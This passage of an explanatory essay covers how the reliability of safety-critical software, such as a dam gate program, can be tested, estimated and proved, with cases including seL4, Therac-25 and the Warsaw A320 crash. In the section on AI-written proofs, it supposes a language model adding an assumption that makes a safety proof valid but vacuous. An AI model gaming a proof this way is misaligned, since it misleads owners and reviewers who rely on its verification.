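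Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. For one military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

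At a single dam, a software fault that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years would probably never show up. But a program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years, and fixing any one of them would leave that rate almost unchanged.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), projected these gains for a program from an earlier experiment. By its sixth repair, the program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults for it to meet the limit for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

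#### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli point out that if a system receives inputs rarely, and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they can run years of operation very quickly. They calculate that testing for a chance of failure of one in a billion over ten hours would take more than a million years if the system receives ten inputs a second. It would take about 32 years at one input an hour, and 16 months at one a day.

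They expected this to help few control systems, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input. But it helps the gate program, which seldom handles a flood. If a simulator can run a complete flood in one second, all 2,995 floods take about 50 minutes.

The simulation would support a claim about real floods only if its simulated floods resembled real ones. Suppose only one real flood in 5,000 is large enough to reveal the interaction. Even if the simulator draws floods in the right proportions, there is a 55% chance that none of the 2,995 simulated floods will be that large. The claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 would still be correct. If the testers drew only on a few decades of local records, they might leave out such floods, and running more tests would not help.

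Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests practical. Doubts about the test equipment then matter more than the number of tests. The simulator may model the water incorrectly, and the part that checks each result may accept a wrong one. At Taum Sauk, the program would have passed every time in a simulator that assumed the level sensors stayed at a fixed height.

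### Comparing the results with a safety standard

The international standard IEC 61508 sets targets for electronic safety systems at four safety integrity levels. It limits failures per demand for functions needed no more than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often or constantly. The table gives the upper limit for each level and how much testing without a failure is needed to support it at 95% confidence.

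| Level | Failures per demand, below | Faultless demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Faultless running needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 10^−5 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 10^−6 | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10^−7 | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10^−8 | 34,000 years |

Critical railway signalling often has to meet level 4, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*. If the invented dam has five floods a year, the hourly target applies to it, and one failure in 1,000 floods is about 5.7 × 10^−7 failures an hour, which is within level 2.

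Lundteigen and Rausand give these figures as targets for random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. For software, the standard recommends stricter development practices at higher levels. A supplier may therefore call a program "level 3" because the programmers followed the level 3 practices, even if nobody has measured how often it fails. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the people who depended on the standard still did not agree on what following those practices showed about the finished program.

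Aviation regulators took a similar approach. The industry's software guidelines set no numerical targets, because no available method could estimate software errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure rate and then certifying the program by a method that cannot show it meets that requirement.

Under UK nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, by contrast, designers could never assume that safety software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, however good it seemed. If a plant needed better protection than that, they had to add it somewhere else.

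### Evidence from before the tests

Most people judge a program by its tests and also by who wrote it, how simple it is, and how well similar programs have worked. Littlewood and Strigini show how Bayesian statistics could take this other evidence into account. In this approach, a person starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it after each new observation.

They start with an observer who has no opinion about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is

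t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the gate program has run for ten years without a fault, it has an even chance of running for another ten without one. The observer would have to watch a billion faultless hours before the chance of a billion more was even.

In the simplest version of the formula, evidence from before the test counts as b extra hours of faultless running, so t₀ becomes b + t₀. Suppose the owner wants an even chance that the program will run for another million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The earlier evidence would then have to count as 999,000 hours, and the test would add almost nothing to it.

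The past experience of the company that wrote the program is unlikely to provide that much confidence. If its methods produced an adequate program in each of ten earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, that the next program will be adequate too. Even this figure holds only if the new program is similar to the earlier ones and all ten are known to have been adequate. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not enough to justify the strictest limits.

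In 2011 they thought this evidence would be more useful for estimating the chance that the program has no dangerous fault at all than for estimating how often it fails, because simple design, careful review and mathematical proof all aim to remove every fault. Suppose the evidence gives the gate program a 90% chance of having no such fault, and that a program with a fault fails in one flood in 1,000. If the program passes 1,000 simulated floods, the chance that it has a fault drops from 10% to about 4%. The chance that it fails in the next flood is then about one in 25,000. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 75,000 simulated floods without a failure.

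The result depends heavily on the 90%. If the evidence justified only 50%, the same tests would leave a chance of about one in 3,700. Littlewood and Strigini complain that hardly anyone collects the records that could support such a percentage, such as how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

Some safety engineers reject these probabilities for design faults because they think people are more likely to deceive themselves when given a precise number. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of development practices to another is already claiming that it makes accidents less likely. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, engineers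 who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

Littlewood and Strigini also say that readers have wrongly credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can show, often put at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, which can range from a nuclear shutdown program a few lines long to the huge network of programs that runs air traffic control. The gate program is probably closer to the shutdown program, as long as its designers keep it small and leave the display screens and record-keeping to a separate program.

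### Programs written by separate teams

Another approach is to have several teams write the program independently and let the versions vote on each result. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are unrelated, at least two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show how much this figure depends on the failures being unrelated. If they are related, the true figure could be thousands of times higher, and finding out would take a test as long as the one that voting was meant to avoid.

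Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

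Most of the versions were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been unrelated, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such cases. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. In checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the second point might be at one end instead of between the other two. Students at different universities made the same mistakes.

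Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions written by perfectly separate teams can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one flood in 100 is hard, and each version fails in half of the hard floods but never in the others. Each version then fails in one flood in 200. Two versions both fail in a quarter of the hard floods, which is one flood in 400. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail in only one flood in 40,000.

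The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the results may not extend to other programs and voting may still help, though less than the theory predicts. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed the main finding. They add that experiments can show two versions failing together more often than independent versions would, but cannot show that very reliable versions fail independently, because the shared failures would be too rare to see.

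Separate versions are more useful when a disagreement between them triggers a safe action. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Floodgates on a river have no setting that is always safe, as a red signal is for trains. And if three teams wrote the invented dam's program from the same specification, all three versions would include the speed limit and the wait, so their results would agree even while water passed over the dam.

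Cost used to be a major objection, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. The lower cost does not remove shared faults, and versions from one model may have more of them than the students' programs did, because they all come from the same training. Different models may also share faults, because they may have learned from much of the same code. Anyone who wants to rely on a vote among the versions should first repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment on the program in question.

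Versions that are cheap to write could still make testing easier. Testers can run two versions on millions of simulated floods and examine every flood in which their commands differ, since at least one version must be wrong or the specification must be unclear. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both versions may be wrong.

### Failures that a simple test would have caught

Testing cannot show that a program achieves the lowest failure rates, but many real failures come from code that nobody tested even once. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data. Each program runs on many computers at once and is designed to keep working when some of them break down.

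The failures looked hard to predict because they tended to need an unusual sequence of events, with particular inputs from a very large range, as Nakata (2021) explains in a summary with the same title. A tester trying random sequences could have searched for years without finding the right one. But Yuan and colleagues found that almost all the failures needed no more than three computers to reproduce, even though the real systems were much larger.

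The most severe failures, in which most or all users lost service or data, had a common pattern. An unusual sequence of events caused a minor error, which the program detected but handled incorrectly. This incorrect handling accounted for 92% of these failures. In some cases the error-handling code was empty or contained only a note to finish it later. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of this code could have prevented most of the failures.

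In such a test, the tester causes the error directly and watches what the program does next, so nobody has to discover the unusual sequence that would lead to it. At the invented dam, a technician can unplug the level sensor during a simulated flood. The program may raise an alarm, keep using the last level indefinitely, or treat the missing signal as a full reservoir and open every gate. The result is useful whether a real sensor would fail because of lightning, driftwood or a loose cable.

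A list of every error the program can detect gives testers a manageable job. If the list has 40 errors, testers need only 120 tests to trigger each one in a calm period, during a flood and while a gate is moving. They should also trigger pairs of errors, because one flood may cause several.

The study's figures may not apply to programs that control dam gates. Programs designed to survive breakdowns contain a lot of error-handling code, and users report only the failures that this code did not handle, so faults in it are likely to be common in the sample. The researchers also knew which failure each test had to catch. But the main finding, that code for rare situations gets little testing, probably applies to gate programs too, because a dam can run for years without needing that code.

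The approach also works only if the program detects that something is wrong. At Taum Sauk the control program had no error to handle, because the low readings looked normal. In a different simple test, staff could have filled the reservoir slowly on a calm day while someone watched the lowest part of the wall. They would have seen the water approach the top before it touched the probes.

At Braskereidfoss, a full test of the gate motors would have required water over the top of the dam. Staff could have tested the motors in dry gatehouses every month and found nothing wrong. The 1992 analysis of where the water would go revealed the danger.

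## Proving properties of the program

A proof about a program shows that every possible run has some property, including runs nobody tested. At the invented dam, the property might be that the outflow never rises by more than 100 cubic metres a second within an hour. A proof can cover every flood at once because it is derived from the program's instructions without running them. It can therefore replace many of the tests that compare a program with its specification. But it cannot show whether a backup probe hangs low enough to get wet, because the program's instructions don't set the probe's height.

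### No single method works for every program

Take any program P and disconnect it from the gates so that it cannot move them. Then write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run P.
2. When P finishes, open the gate.

Suppose a new program runs another program, P, and opens a gate only if P finishes. A method that could decide, for every program, whether it ever opens the gate could then also decide whether any given P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can answer this second question, known as the halting problem, for every program. Therefore no method can decide for every program whether it ever opens the gate.

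In modern terms, he supposes that such a method exists and uses it to build a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and applies the method to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". When given its own text, it finishes only if the method predicts that it will not, so the method is wrong about at least one program.

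Henry Rice extended the result in 1953. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) explains that no procedure can decide from a program's text whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and only some programs have it. The proof uses the same construction but replaces opening the gate with other behaviour. Properties of the text itself, such as whether it contains the word "gate", are easy to check.

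These theorems rule out a method that handles every program, always finishes and is always right, but it can still be possible to prove what one particular program will do. If a program's only instruction is "open the gate", anyone can see what it will do. Other short programs are much harder to predict. A few lines of code could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the gate on finding one. To predict whether that gate will ever open, someone would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is true.

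Designers can avoid much of the difficulty by restricting how they write programs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) points out that halting is decidable for some languages expressive enough for writing device drivers, the programs that operate equipment. A gate program could likewise use only loops that repeat a fixed number of times.

Turing's argument also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real gate controller has a fixed amount, so the halting problem does not apply to it. The controller has a finite number of states, and a computer can in principle follow every possible step from each state until no new states appear.

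A computer could in principle answer the question by checking every possible state, but each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. A controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and no computer could check them all one by one.

### Model checking two gates

A model checker is a program that explores every state of a simplified design. Suppose a small version of the invented dam has two gates, A and B, which must never move at the same time because the river would rise too fast for the anglers. Each gate is resting, cleared to move, or moving, and follows these rules:

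- A resting gate becomes cleared if the other gate is not moving.
- A cleared gate starts to move.
- A moving gate finishes and rests again.

Two gates with three conditions each have 3 × 3 = 9 states. The checker starts with both gates resting and lists every state that one more step could produce. Either gate may take the next step, so it follows both possibilities.

| Steps from the start | New states found (gate A, gate B) |
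|---|---|
| 0 | resting, resting |
| 1 | cleared, resting; resting, cleared |
| 2 | moving, resting; cleared, cleared; resting, moving |
| 3 | moving, cleared; cleared, moving |
| 4 | moving, moving |

The last row breaks the rule. The checker prints the steps that led there: A is cleared, B is cleared, A starts, B starts. Each gate was cleared while the other was not moving. Tests in which the two gates acted a few seconds apart would probably not have revealed the fault.

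The designer can fix the program by making it clear a gate only if the other is resting. The checker then finds only five possible states: both gates resting, or either gate cleared or moving while the other rests. The two gates never move together in any of these states, so the rule holds for every order of steps, however long the dam operates.

This result depends on the model treating "look at the other gate and become cleared" as a single step. If the real program looks first and records the clearance later, both gates could look before either had recorded anything, and the fault would return. A program that never moved either gate would also pass the check. Engineers therefore check both safety properties, which define what must never happen, and liveness properties, which define what must eventually happen.

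Larger models quickly become difficult to check. The model's nine states become 8.1 billion if it records each gate's opening in 100 steps, the water level in 150 one-centimetre steps and the ten-minute wait in seconds. A third gate would raise that to 2.43 trillion. Heiser (2019), in *Verification and seL4*, calls this state-space explosion and contrasts model checking with theorem proving, which can handle infinitely many states but takes a great deal of human work.

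Theorem proving uses invariants to avoid checking every combination of conditions. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. For the repaired gates, the invariant is "at most one gate is not resting". It is true at the start, when both gates are resting. Only a new clearance could make it false, and a gate receives clearance only if the other is resting, so it stays true. If clearance required all other gates to be resting, the same argument would cover 20 gates, even though they have about 3.5 billion combinations of conditions.

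Finding a useful invariant is often the hard part of a proof. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) traces this to Rice's theorem, which implies that no prover can be fully automatic for all programs. Users therefore have to help, for instance by supplying loop invariants, which people without training find hard to write.

### Adding the water

The two-gate model leaves out the water, which is the reason for having gates. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) defines a hybrid system as a discrete program with an analog environment. The program jumps from one instruction to the next, while the water level changes smoothly and can take infinitely many values.

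*Water level controller* (Bredereke, 2003) is a small example written for a university course. A valve fills a tank, and the level rises by 1 unit per unit of time while the valve is open and falls by 2 while it is closed. The controller commands the valve to close at level 10 and to open at level 5, but the valve takes 2 units of time to respond. The level therefore rises to 12 before falling, then falls to 1 before rising again. If the level starts at 1, this cycle repeats exactly, so the level always stays between 1 and 12.

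Bredereke wrote it for HyTech, a model checker that Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi describe in *HyTech*. The tool computes with whole ranges of values, so it can cover infinitely many water levels in a few steps.

Such a computation does not always finish. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) examines which hybrid systems a general method can analyse. It studies reachability, which is whether a system can ever enter a given condition, such as water above the top of a dam. In the paper's tank example, the level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second in one valve position and rises by 1 to 3 in the other.

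"What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?" gives a method for determining whether a system can ever reach a given state. The method works for every system whose quantities change at rates within fixed bounds, provided that the system never compares two quantities that change according to different rules, and resets a quantity whenever the rule for its change switches. Without these restrictions, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no method can solve it for every system. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to a system of ordinary clocks is enough to make the problem undecidable. A timer that counts how long a gate motor has run, and pauses when the motor rests, is a stopwatch.

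The reason is roughly that a quantity with unlimited decimal places can store unlimited information. With that quantity as memory, the system can simulate any program, so a general method for deciding which states the system can reach would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A reservoir violates the second restriction, because its level does not reset when a gate moves. Bredereke's tank also violates it, yet a person can work out the tank's behaviour by hand. As with ordinary programs, the theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but it may still be possible to find the answer for a particular dam.

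The inequality worked out earlier for the invented dam is a short proof. It covers every sudden and steady flood in which the inflow starts at most 391 cubic metres a second above the outflow, including a gap of 217.3, which a tester would be unlikely to try. Engineers can often prove that more complicated dams are safe by overestimating the danger. If the water stays below the top at the fastest rate of rise they consider possible, it will stay below the top at every slower rate. If it would reach the top at that fastest rate, the dam may still be safe, but they need a more exact model to find out.

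A model checker would find the flood that overtops the dam if its model included the water, the speed limit and the wait. As with simulation, the modeller would also have to allow floods that large.

#### Chaos and computational irreducibility

Undecidability is different from chaos, though people sometimes confuse them. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start keep multiplying, so forecasts soon fail even if the rules are simple and known. An error of one millimetre that doubled every hour would exceed a metre after ten hours. The water balance of the invented reservoir is not chaotic, because two copies that start one centimetre apart, with the same inflow and outflow, stay one centimetre apart. A rule in the program can still magnify the difference, for instance if only one copy reaches the level at which the speed limit is lifted.

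The weather that fills the reservoir is chaotic, so nobody can forecast the inflow on a particular day next year, but a proof needs only an upper limit on the inflow.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if it has no shortcut, so that working out its millionth step requires going through all the steps before it. The rise of the invented reservoir in a steady flood has a shortcut, because one formula gives the peak. A complicated gate program might not have one, and engineers would then have to simulate it second by second. This is easy for a single flood, since the simulation runs far faster than the water rises, but it becomes a problem when they want to cover all floods by simulation alone.

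### What engineers have proved

The best-known proof of a working program concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can disrupt every other program on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code, except for the part that starts the computer, behave as a mathematical specification allows.

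The researchers who verified the seL4 kernel used three descriptions of it. The most abstract gives the effect of each operation, the middle one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the last is the C code itself. They proved that the middle description does only what the abstract one permits, and that the C code does only what the middle one permits. The proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL verified each step. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the 200,000 lines of proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages.

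The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six person-years. Updating the proof after they added several large features took another 1.5 to 2 person-years.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered 144 more, mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and missed updates. Many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

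Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, 600 lines written directly for the processor, and the compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, were all correct. For some processors, later work has removed the need to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel and that the hardware behaves as modelled. A cosmic ray can violate the assumption about hardware by changing a value in memory.

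*New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) recounts how James Fetzer questioned whether verifying a model of a program shows anything about how dependable the running program is. Another group argued that a proof convinces people because they read and discuss it, which they cannot do with thousands of pages produced for a computer. This second objection is weaker now that a small, independent program can check each step. Fetzer's objection still applies to the gap between the model and the hardware, but the seL4 project made that gap much smaller and listed what remained.

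#### Checking designs at Amazon

Amazon's engineers have mostly checked designs instead of finished code, which takes far less work. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, published in 2015, describes their use of TLA+, a mathematical language for describing a system and the properties it should have. By then they had used it on ten large systems, and engineers could learn it in two to three weeks.

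An engineer working on DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres, had already written informal proofs, tested the code with simulated network faults and run it under heavy load for long periods. He then spent a couple of weeks describing part of the design in the specification language TLA+. A model checker running on ten computers found a combination of failures and recovery steps that could lose data. The shortest sequence that produced the loss had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the problem.

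Amazon's models include the operating environment. The engineers state their assumptions, such as that a working network connection delivers messages, and add crashes, disk errors and the actions of human operators. The checker tries these events in every order the model allows.

New users ask how they can know that the finished code matches the checked design, and the article answers "we do not know". Amazon has since narrowed this gap. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe a tool introduced in 2023 that compares records from running systems with the specification. The tool can reveal a mismatch only in behaviour that has occurred. They also report that many engineers struggled with TLA+ and now use P, a language closer to ordinary programming.

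Some failures fall outside the properties that are usually checked. A brief overload can make a service respond late, so customers' programs resend their requests, which keeps the service overloaded after the original cause has gone. Brooker and Desai say that Amazon increasingly uses simulation to study such behaviour. Both accounts come from people at Amazon who favour these methods, and neither compares similar projects with and without them. The DynamoDB fault is still good evidence for the methods, because so much other checking had missed it.

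### The Airbus at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The official report (transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, 1996) shows how the rules for the brakes contributed.

Two of the aircraft's braking devices are dangerous in flight. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, and thrust reversers turn the force of the engines forwards. The designers therefore allowed them to work only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground:

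- The spoilers could rise if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers could work only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

The crew had received warnings of sudden wind changes and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The wind had also moved behind the aircraft, which further raised its speed over the ground. To counter a crosswind, the pilot banked to the right, so the right gear touched the runway first, 770 metres from its start. The left gear touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds neither rule was satisfied, and the crew could not override them. The wheel brakes could work only once the wheels reached a certain speed, about four seconds after the left gear touched.

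The aircraft could not stop in the remaining 1,275 metres of wet runway. It left the end at 72 knots (about 133 kilometres an hour) and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

The report names the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, because they continued the landing despite the tailwind and could still have climbed away for another attempt. It treats the braking rules as a contributing factor. A rough calculation supports giving weight to both. If the aircraft had slowed from its first touch at the average rate it later achieved, it would have stopped within the last hundred metres of runway. Landing so fast and so far along the runway had left very little margin, and the delay in slowing used it up.

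The braking logic met its specification, so a proof comparing the two would have succeeded. But the specification relied on a hidden assumption that an aircraft on the runway has weight on both main gears or fast-turning wheels on both, which was false for nine seconds.

Mathematical methods could still have helped if somebody had applied them to the aircraft and runway as well as the program. A model with separate variables for "on the runway", "left gear loaded" and "right gear loaded" would let a checker search for cases in which the aircraft is on the runway but the spoilers cannot rise. It would find a landing on one gear almost immediately. But the modeller has to separate being on the runway from what the sensors report. After the accident, Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation and reported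 that this helped to identify ambiguities and gaps.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Proving properties of a program may now be taking less work, because language models can write much of the proof. Proofs suit them well, since a separate program checks every step and nobody has to trust the author. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how people can use language models with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Starting from a description of an algorithm, they use the models to write the specification and the code, look for invariants and construct the proof. When the checker rejects something, they use its output to guide the next attempt. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether models can fix problems in real software and supply machine-checked proofs with the fixes.

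If AI models can write proofs reliably, a dam owner could afford a proof for a gate program and a new one after every change. Much of the 20 person-years behind seL4 went into work that a checker can verify, which makes it the kind most open to automation. A person would still have to read the specification and the assumptions, because the checker doesn't test whether either is correct.

A checker can accept a proof that is correct but useless, the danger referred to in the title of *Verified but Vacuous* (2026). Suppose an owner asks a model to prove that water never passes over the dam. The model could add the assumption that inflow never exceeds outflow. The proof would then be valid but would cover none of the floods that matter. Dafny also lets programmers mark a statement as true without proof or switch off checking for part of a program. A reviewer can search the text for these markings,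 but a bad assumption is harder to spot.

A reviewer can test a proof that a dam is safe by replacing the program that controls its gates with a version that never opens them. If the proof checker still accepts the proof, either the property is too weak or the assumptions exclude every real flood.

Writing the right property is a separate problem. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that people usually write requirements in ordinary language, which is often ambiguous. Someone has to turn a requirement such as "The river must never rise faster than people standing in it can get out" into a number before anyone can prove that the program meets it. A model might suggest 100 cubic metres a second per hour because other dams use similar limits. To find out whether that is slow enough, somebody has to go to the river and see where the anglers stand and how long they take to reach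 the bank.

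## Limiting the harm of behaviour nobody predicted

Testing and proof leave some of a program's behaviour unknown, but engineers can still limit the effects of that behaviour. If a steel stop keeps a gate from opening more than halfway, no command can open it further, whether the command comes from a typing error, a false reading or an interaction nobody thought of. The engineers only need to know how much water a half-open gate lets through. But the stop also prevents the gate from opening fully when a flood requires it.

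### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed these accidents from lawsuits and government files.

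The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons directly, or with X-rays made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes its three positions: one for electrons, one for X-rays, and one with a mirror that staff used to line up the patient with ordinary light. The strong beam was safe only with the turntable in the X-ray position. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against a mismatch, but AECL left this job mainly to software in the Therac-25.

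AECL's 1983 safety analysis was a fault tree that left out software errors because the company believed testing had reduced them. The company put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion but did not justify the number.

#### A correction made within eight seconds

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. Leveson and Turner trace the overdose through these steps:

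1. One part of the program read her first entry, chose the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. This part checked for corrections only during the first of several short delays within those eight seconds. It missed her correction, which came later.
3. Another part, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
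4. The program never compared the beam settings with the turntable, so the screen showed "beam ready".

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. The two gates in the model-checking example could move together for a similar reason if each checked the other before either had recorded its own clearance. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, a supplement to Leveson and Turner's article, the machine's software also tested and set shared values in separate steps.

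The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, over about a square centimetre. The radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the display showed a dose far too small. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and a "pause", which normally meant a minor problem. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The machine often paused, so she pressed the key to continue, and he felt a second shock. He died five months later.

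AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one reportedly said it could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and another man received an overdose that killed him within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that the fault depended on typing speed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it.

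#### A counter that returned to zero

The overdose in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987 had a different cause. While the machine prepared for treatment, the program ran one routine hundreds of times and added one to a counter each time. It checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. Leveson and Turner explain that the counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, while the turntable was still in the mirror position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died that April from complications of the overdose.

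AECL's correction was to have the program set the counter to a fixed number instead of adding to it. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer thought that correcting one error at a time was enough. According to Leveson and Turner, a director there wrote that his centre could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse, whereas the program had waited for three high readings in a row.

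Such a circuit measures radiation, so it works regardless of what mistake the program made. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler overdoses, which hospitals had not yet received, would also have prevented the second Yakima overdose. He had an interest in defending those changes, but a circuit that stops an excessive beam would plausibly have worked against both faults.

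The Therac-20 provides stronger evidence because its software contained the same fault that led the Therac-25 to give two patients fatal overdoses in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students made unusual corrections on the keyboard, and some of these triggered the fault. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

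### Why a floodgate has no safe position

Switching off a radiotherapy beam may delay a treatment, but it is safe. Stopping a train or the pumps at Taum Sauk is usually safe too. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a broken part leaves it in a safe condition. Ballard and Lewin, in *Reliability principles for spillway gates and bottom outlets*, point out that a floodgate can't be made fail-safe, because an open gate can endanger people downstream and a shut one can endanger the dam. They add that features meant to protect the gate from damage may stop it opening. A switch that cuts the power to an overheating motor, for example, could leave the gate shut during a flood.

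Designers still have to choose what the gate does when something breaks. Gates at Victoria Dam in Sri Lanka open under gravity and need power to close, according to NS Energy, so a power cut cannot keep them shut. The gate at Cleveland Dam is a drum gate, a hollow steel structure that floats on water in a chamber. If the chamber drains, the gate sinks and opens. *Drum gates are complex mechanical systems* lists eight drum gate incidents, and in six of them a gate opened unintentionally. In 1986, a painting contractor left rubbish inside a gate at Guernsey Dam in Wyoming. The rubbish blocked a drain, and the gate filled with water and partly opened.

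Motor-driven gates often stay where they are when the power fails. At the invented dam, this is harmless on an ordinary day, when 50 cubic metres of water flow in and out each second. But if the inflow exceeds the outflow by 100 cubic metres a second, the reservoir fills in eight hours and twenty minutes, and if the difference is 400, it fills in two hours and five minutes. Stopping when in doubt is therefore safe only for a limited time, and something else has to take over before the reservoir is full.

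### Choosing an override level

Suppose the owner of the invented dam installs a float near the top of the reservoir and wires it directly to the gate motors. When the water lifts the float, all three gates open fully within 15 minutes, whatever the program commands.

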